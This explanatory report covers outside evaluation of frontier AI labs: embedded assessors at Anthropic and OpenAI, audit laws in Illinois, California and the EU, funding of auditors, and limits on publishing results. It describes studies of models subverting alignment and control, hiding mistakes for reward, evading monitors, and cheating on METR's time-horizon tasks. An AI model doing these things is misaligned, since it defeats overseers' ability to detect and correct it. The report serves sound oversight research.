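Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work in its offices to notice dangerous behavior early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, the French technology site Clubic notes. One difference is that Anthropic invited the evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave.

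The company has three levels of access:

1. An evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs the company's permission to publish.
2. An evaluator sees more and can publish without permission, subject to limited redactions.
3. An evaluator also gets access close to an employee's.

New partners generally start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills. SecureBio, which is at this first level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and may get wider rights when it finishes.

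METR was the only evaluator at the third level when Anthropic announced the scheme on October 15. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

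Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications, and the architecture of its models. Of these, withholding the architecture is the most likely to interfere with a technical assessment. Anthropic fears leaks because the same evaluators may also work with its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents some of the people best able to spot a mistake from checking the team's evidence.

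Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is a more conventional business arrangement. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to expose flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, about twenty times the budget of the American government's center. If the money materializes, it could pay to train many more evaluators than a non-profit funded by donations could, though most of them would learn on contracts that developers pay for.

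### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has a defined task, and OpenAI provides the access that it and the assessor agree is needed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that access can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models.

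Apollo Research has the most detailed public agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods their developer uses to align and control them. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

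Embedding will let Apollo see training data, the results of training runs and, where available, the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Suppose a model sometimes hides a mistake and earns a high reward for doing so. A test of the finished model might reveal this, but the training records could show what caused it and whether the company's changes removed the cause.

The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on accounts from evaluators and companies, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

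| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | Four claims about subversion by models |
| Access to information | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Agreed models, periods and records |
| Access to employees | Company encourages them to share information | Only those OpenAI has authorized; Apollo can suggest others |
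| What the company can withhold | A few categories fixed in advance | Information that is infeasible or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property |
| Redactions | Limited to those narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavorable. That promise is useful, but almost any internal document could count as "intellectual property" or "confidential information". Apollo's best protection is therefore its right to publicly explain the limits of its work. If OpenAI redacts important evidence, Apollo can tell readers that a conclusion rests on material they cannot see and how much this should reduce their confidence.

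Apollo is also under an unusual rule that it cannot publish a finding based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team ignored a warning, Apollo can look for the warning in the records it is allowed to see and, if it finds nothing, ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

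The rule prevents evaluators from publishing office rumors as findings. But it most limits the use of facts that nobody wrote down, which are the ones an outsider most needs employees for. Employees may also hesitate to speak if they expect Apollo to reveal what they said when it asks the company for confirmation.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. When OpenAI announced the pilot, a second assessment, of the company's monitoring systems, still depended on an agreement about its scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

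Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI behavior, will evaluate OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organizations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results influence releases.

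Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behavior. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them. The work could well make models safer, but Goodfire is closer to a hired specialist than to an auditor. The newsletter thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

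### Does the pilot meet Altman's pledge?

Several safety researchers say it does not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they reveal blind spots. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Tomek Korbak calls the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to retreat from quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers.

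OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, argues that the company is sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for testing its safety claims.

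Both sides describe the same agreements accurately. Apollo will see some training data, which outside evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen before, and this is a large improvement for anyone studying how a model learns to deceive. But an employee does not ordinarily need permission to talk to most colleagues, and does not have to stop when a problem leads outside an agreed question. On the published terms, "employee-like" is not a fair description of the pilot, though it fits METR's position at Anthropic reasonably well.

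The narrow questions have another drawback. In September, OpenAI had wanted assessors to check whether its teams followed the conditions in their safety cases, but the newsletter thezvi objects that none of the four November projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could therefore find that a monitoring system works well without learning that a team had been allowed to switch it off.

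OpenAI links the pilot to the White House accord, in which it says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The pilot may well satisfy that commitment, because the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Accenture is the hardest case under the researchers' letter. It earns money by helping other businesses adopt new technology, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers beyond any single evaluation contract. The letter's second condition would exclude Accenture if its other business with Anthropic were significant. Accenture is also investing its own money in the partnership, which it would have trouble recovering if Anthropic became dissatisfied and ended the arrangement.

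Anthropic agrees that direct payment is not ideal. It says it will fund Accenture's work for now because it is important and urgent, but the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. A pooled fund would make an evaluator's next payment depend less on its findings. But it would not affect Accenture's other income from developers, so the letter's condition on commercial business would still matter.

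Accenture is probably large enough to do without Anthropic's money, whereas a small testing firm might go bankrupt if a developer dropped it. But Accenture's size does less to change its incentives, because the partners who run the Anthropic account will still want to keep it.

METR, by contrast, avoids company money but has personal connections to the people it assesses. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers the charge of financial dependence, but people who share friends and beliefs with a company's staff may still trust them too readily.

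METR's record offers some evidence both for and against its independence. Its staff found real vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, which a captured evaluator would have little reason to look for. But METR admitted making concessions to companies in its 2026 risk report, and it made them to all participants, whatever their social ties. Its dependence on access that companies grant voluntarily may therefore threaten its independence more than its social ties do.

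METR also works in both companies, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed in both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organizations control oversight. Anthropic is talking to several more organizations, including Hugging Face, and adding them could reduce this concentration. But Nvidia, which has large commercial interests in AI, has bought Hugging Face.

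### Can six people examine a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," although he would rather have them there than not. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with reports, test results and records of training runs. In his experience, two auditors in a large organization find genuine problems wherever they have time to look, but nobody should assume the rest of the organization is safe.

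The amount of material supports him. When Anthropic searched its records for breaches in August, about 9.2 million transcripts remained after the first automated filter. Six people each reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to read them all. METR's team will have to read samples or delegate the reading to AI models, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If it uses models, it will need to check that they have not missed or misread important cases.

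John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, takes a more favorable view and hopes that Anthropic's approach becomes standard. He argues that a model going out of control is a business risk, so companies gain from this kind of oversight. Small teams have also been productive on narrow targets. One person found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, and two people found more in OpenAI's. But six people cannot search a whole company thoroughly enough to show that no serious flaw remains.

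They may not have to, because a good examiner can ask the company for its own analysis, test the weakest parts of it and look at how staff handled past warnings. The embedded team can therefore use the work of Anthropic's internal evaluators if it checks enough of the evidence itself to notice when that work is misleading. Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. The non-profits would struggle to supply those evaluators. Apollo had only 15 to 20 staff in January 2026, so its six people at OpenAI are around a third of the organization, unless it has grown considerably since then.

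Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Developers worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, which helps explain why OpenAI kept its devices on the premises and why Anthropic separates METR's embedded team from the rest of METR.

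By early December 2026, the published results were mostly reviews and short investigations rather than long embedded work. METR had reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, covering the part on misalignment in high-stakes settings in October and the part on automated research in November. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring exercise took place before the November agreements. Apollo plans two reports from its new project, the first on training and the second on tests, internal use and detection. It did not announce a starting date, but if its team began in mid-November, the four months would end in mid-March 2027.

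## Laws that license or require outside evaluation

METR and Apollo work inside developers' offices because the developers invited them. Laws can make outside evaluation less dependent on invitations. They can license evaluators, by deciding who is qualified and giving them an official status, or require developers to hire one. Most American states that have acted so far want to license evaluators, and only Illinois requires developers to use them. The European Union has given a public body the right to test models itself.

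### California and Connecticut

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Companies, universities and non-profits can apply. Applicants will have to show technical expertise, independence from the companies they assess and control over their conflicts of interest. They must also state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency can withdraw an IVO's status for reasons such as false statements, missing records or poor cybersecurity.

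The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and it gives IVOs no right to see a model. IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their methods, governance and funding, so the state may never learn what they found. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a standards commission and let IVOs assess systems against an "advanced safety standard" as well as existing law, according to a California Assembly analysis.

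Developers have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could create some demand for audits without a mandate, but it could also attract developers who want a document to show a judge more than they want to find faults.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors will pay annual fees to help fund the registry. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a firm that only measures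 how well a model can hack would not have to register.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a smaller pilot. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. As in California, companies take part voluntarily and may gain some help in civil lawsuits. The pilot covers AI systems as people use them, whereas most other American measures concentrate on frontier models and catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues think more laws should cover systems in use, because a bank or hospital needs to know how a model performs in its own work.

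### What Illinois requires

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

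From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it is complying.

The auditor therefore checks the company's conduct and does not have to test the model. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to measure whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor would check whether the company ran the test and whether anyone had the authority to act on the result, but would not have to repeat the test. The developer writes its own plan, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one. A good auditor may be able to point this out in the required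 assessment of internal controls.

No state body decides which auditors are qualified. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired a few specialists might meet this test. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether, for example, Accenture's joint investment with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

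The law gives auditors broad access. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not specify who settles disputes over what is necessary. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending such disputes to an arbitration authority with binding powers. They would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a developer could not pass by withholding documents.

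The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

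A developer that fails to have an audit faces a small fine, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and a thorough audit could easily cost more. Developers will probably comply because refusing an audit would be embarrassing, but the fine alone gives them little reason to pay for a good audit.

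### The European Commission as evaluator

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 92 of the act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office needs to investigate a risk on a European scale. The Commission can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

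UK AISI and the American center have no such power. But a right of access is useful only to an office that can run the tests. The AI Office has some practice, since it ran hacking challenges alongside Britain and Australia in the International Network's third exercise. It also planned to buy expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts on subjects such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. The contracts were worth about €9 million in total, roughly one year's budget for the American center.

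The EU also creates demand for private evaluators through its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the Code specifies when developers need independent assessments. Broadly, signatories whose models may pose systemic risks must have them evaluated by qualified outsiders as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Illinois has no such exception. The European rule better reflects the shortage of evaluators, but it also lets developers benefit from that shortage.

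### Bills in Congress and other states

Two federal proposals would combine licensing with a mandate. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the House bill on the testing center, and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require audits twice a year by IVOs that the center licenses. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license them. Kalkar and colleagues listed the state of these and other measures in October:

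| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Government Operations Agency | None |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Government Operations Agency (registration) | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | Department of Consumer Protection | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Nobody; the act sets criteria | Yearly audit from 2028 |
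| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted | Nobody; the state is studying IVOs | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Attorney General | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | The US center | Audit twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced | Commerce Department | Assessment twice a year |

Both proposals have the same early-January deadline as the House bill on the center. Either would give the center or its parent department a large new task that would require many more staff to do well.

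The discussion draft would also shield IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. That should encourage firms to enter the market, but it removes a reason to be careful, since nobody could sue an auditor for a negligent report. The draft would also override some state laws on AI. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own, provided that the federal rules require audits at least as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois audit duty and replace it with something weaker.

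### How much an audit can establish

A law that only uses the word "audit" doesn't specify how thorough the auditor must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 matches current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and examines risks across the organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 reduce this reliance on trust further, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

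The Illinois law does not specify an assurance level. Its rules on access and its coverage of internal controls would allow an audit close to AAL-2, but a cautious auditor might also comply by reading the supplied documents and asking few questions. If the level were stated, the public would know which kind of audit the developer had bought.

Annual audits also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, so a company might release six models between audits. An audit's findings about a model may not hold for the full year, even if its findings about management do. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

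### Licensed private regulators

The idea behind IVOs draws heavily on a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, they argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI and should license private regulators to do it. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those outcomes. The government would check whether they succeeded and withdraw the licenses of those that failed.

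A private regulator of this kind has more power than an auditor because it both writes and enforces the rules. Kalkar and colleagues reject that combination. In their design, legislators and standards bodies set the requirements, IVOs gather evidence, and regulators or courts decide the consequences. Letting private firms design the rules makes sense if they understand the technology far better than any public body, but if they mostly share the developers' outlook, they should not also decide what counts as safe.

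Clark and Hadfield's model works best where a government can measure outcomes, for example by counting car accidents and comparing the clients of one regulator with those of another. But nobody can rank private regulators by how many AI catastrophes they have prevented, since the clients of a lax regulator and a strict one would probably both go years without a catastrophe. The government would then have to inspect the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that licensing was supposed to let it do without. California's law resembles the model in letting each IVO propose its own methods, but IVOs cannot impose rules on anyone.

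### Who should pay the auditor

California and Illinois both let a company pay the auditor that assesses it. Both forbid payment that depends on the result, but the company can still switch auditors the following year.

Kalkar and colleagues take their main warning from the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities built on risky mortgages ended up with ratings that did not reflect their risk.

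This kind of shopping can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer has a serious fault in its safety controls and any one auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developer can sound out five auditors before choosing, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them would miss the fault is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%.

The developer hires that auditor and receives an honest but wrong report. If someone else assigns the auditor, the chance of a miss stays at 20%.

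Selling other services to a client can also compromise an auditor. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company's accounts. American law has since barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice on how to fix the faults they find.

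They would go further and take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Their pooled fund would work as follows:

1. A law obliges developers to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that takes account of how complex their assessments will be.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor IVOs have a part in governing it, and a public body approves its budget and fees.
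3. IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of the question, the methods and the access they need. An allocation committee first rejects bids that fall short on expertise or security, and only then compares prices.
4. The developer can object to the chosen IVO if it has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick its replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. It pays no more for a favorable result, and no more for finding extra faults.

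The fund would divide its money between assessments, a reserve, grants, public reporting and its own administration. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto them. The grants would support training, shared methods and new evaluators, so the levy could also increase evaluation capacity.

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a simpler, voluntary version in July 2025. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. A voluntary fund could start sooner, but members could leave after a bad report.

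The compulsory design has clearer precedents for making an industry fund its own scrutiny than for having a fund assign private auditors to unwilling companies. American public companies must pay a fee to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of new drugs since 1992. In both cases, however, the fees support a public or quasi-public overseer, and public companies still choose the firms that audit their accounts.

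It could also be slow. Competitive bidding for every model would be hard to fit between releases two months apart, so the administrator would need evaluators on standing contracts. The administrator would then become a powerful buyer in a small market, and an evaluator it stopped hiring might have no other customer.

### Whether the evaluators will be there

Some hope that requiring audits will create a supply of auditors, and the German inspection organizations known as TÜV are a partial precedent. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into a system that now covers vehicles and medical devices. The example shows that inspectors can appear quickly when owners want them, but these owners acted voluntarily. California's new laws may have a similar effect by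 signaling future demand for audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step toward audit requirements and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

Opponents worry about the quality of the audits companies will buy in the meantime. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that nobody can yet judge an auditor's quality. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits. Kalkar and colleagues, who favor IVOs, agree with much of this criticism. They write that the criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not exist yet, and they fear that evaluation could be reduced to a checklist.

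The Illinois mandate need not fail for lack of auditors. If ten developers qualified and each audit took eight people three months, the audits would occupy about 20 full-time staff a year. Twice-yearly federal audits of the same size would need about 40. Demanding tests of every major model would need more, between 70 and 670 people by the earlier estimate. The Illinois law is more likely to attract poor auditors than none at all, because an inexperienced firm can offer a cheap audit and no state official has to approve it.

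The states' timetables make this worse. Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. California has until the same day to publish its IVO criteria, and up to a year more to open its registry. The first Illinois audits may therefore go to firms that no state has vetted, though Connecticut may have approved some for its pilot. Kalkar and colleagues suggest judging evaluators at first on what officials can already check, such as expertise and record-keeping, and adding stricter requirements as test methods improve. Illinois could take the same approach by accepting only auditors that another state has approved, once there are enough of them.

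## Why evaluation results are hard to share

Illinois will let developers redact their own audit reports before publication. Under nearly every other arrangement, too, someone other than the evaluator, such as the company being tested or the evaluator's own government, can withhold some or all of a result.

### Who sees a result, and who can stop it

The table compares the terms for publishing results, as far as they are known.

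| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Who receives the full report | Who may redact or block it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exchange, 2025 | The other company's public models | Both companies | Terms not public | Two detailed reports |
| Hired testing firm, such as Irregular | Models due for release | The client | The client, in practice | What the client chooses to publish |
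| UK AISI | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | The developer and the British government | The institute; developers' rights are not public | Reports on selected models |
| The US center | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | Federal agencies | The administration | Very little since June 2026 |
| Classified tests under Executive Order 14409 | Unreleased models, for up to 30 days | Security agencies | The government | No known results |
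| The International Network | Mostly open models | Members | Terms not public | Joint reports and some prompts |
| University researchers | Public models | Whoever they choose | Nobody, but a company can close their accounts | Papers, sometimes after a delay |
| SecureBio, before a release | Unreleased models, some without safeguards | The developer | SecureBio, after the developer has flagged business secrets | A report without hazardous details |
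| METR at Anthropic | Most internal tools and records | Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR's own conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models and records | OpenAI | OpenAI, on broader grounds | Two planned reports |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" | The developer | The developer, with reasons | A summary and a redacted report |
| EU AI Office | Whatever it demands, including source code | The European Commission | The Commission | No guaranteed report |

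Deeper access usually comes with less freedom to publish. University researchers can publish almost anything about a model that they use as ordinary customers, while officials who run classified tests cannot publish on their own authority. The EU's AI Office may soon have the widest access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, draft rules would let it examine a model's weights and have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. But Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to publish what it finds. METR's position at Anthropic is the main exception, though even METR has reasons to be tactful. NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free.

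If a developer can choose how much to publish after reading the findings, the public will mostly hear about the favorable ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four options: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. It recommends detailed reports at least every quarter.

The American institute accepted this weakness in early 2025, when it authorized the data company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could test a model once and then decide whether to share the result with the institute and its foreign counterparts. Scale AI argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own. But when a developer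 shares no result, a government cannot tell whether the model performed badly or was never tested.

### Why a bare score is not enough

Even a score that anyone may publish can mislead people who don't know how the evaluator calculated it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

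The estimate is lowest if cheated attempts count as failures, highest if they count as successes, and in between if the evaluator leaves them out. As a simplified example, suppose that a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 50 hours. It succeeds without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves out the cheated attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

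METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A curve of that kind is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Solving for the horizon gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b).

If b is 0.6, a fairly shallow curve, the three success rates imply horizons of about 25, 81 and 205 hours, so three disputed attempts out of ten change the estimate eightfold. METR's real estimates use many tasks of different lengths, but they are affected in the same way when cheating is common on the longest tasks.

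None of the three ways of counting is right for every purpose. A business that wants to know how much work the model would finish properly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about dangerous abilities might object that the model could perhaps have done the task without cheating. Readers need to know how often the model cheated to choose between the figures, and they need the transcripts to check that count. But transcripts can reveal a developer's secrets, the test questions and sometimes a method of attack.

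### Trade secrets and confidentiality contracts

Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that shows its training records to an outsider without a confidentiality contract could therefore weaken its legal protection, even if the outsider never repeats anything. Since the developer cannot predict everything an evaluator will come across, it has reason to define "confidential" broadly in the contract. The evaluator then has to ask permission whenever it is unsure whether something is covered.

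The public summary of METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring system leaves out some detail. Some of what is missing would probably have helped attackers, but readers could not tell how much OpenAI withheld for that reason and how much it withheld to protect its business.

The problem gets worse when one organization uses another's technology. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditors asked for the data, the agency failed to supply complete data on time. Kalkar and colleagues want laws that require developers to share such information directly with whoever evaluates a product built on their models.

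The usual remedy is to let evaluators read sensitive material without taking it away. OpenAI kept its evaluators' devices on the premises, and the EU's Digital Services Act describes "data vaults" in which researchers can study the records of large online platforms. The act requires researchers to show that their requests are necessary and proportionate, and it lets a platform offer other data that would serve the same purpose. These controls make access safer to grant, but they don't settle what the evaluator may write afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar companies from using confidentiality to suppress important findings, and would revoke the license of any evaluator that mishandles secrets.

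### The dismissals at OpenAI

Company rules on confidential information also affect what employees tell evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and both linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied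 sharing its intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says its investigation found that all three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns and said many of its researchers work productively with outside organizations. The Wall Street Journal's first report,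 quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited unnamed people who said the company believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organization. METR declined to comment, and OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

The dismissals could discourage openness whichever account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what an evaluator is allowed to hear can avoid trouble by saying less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He was relaying what others told him, and they have not confirmed it publicly.

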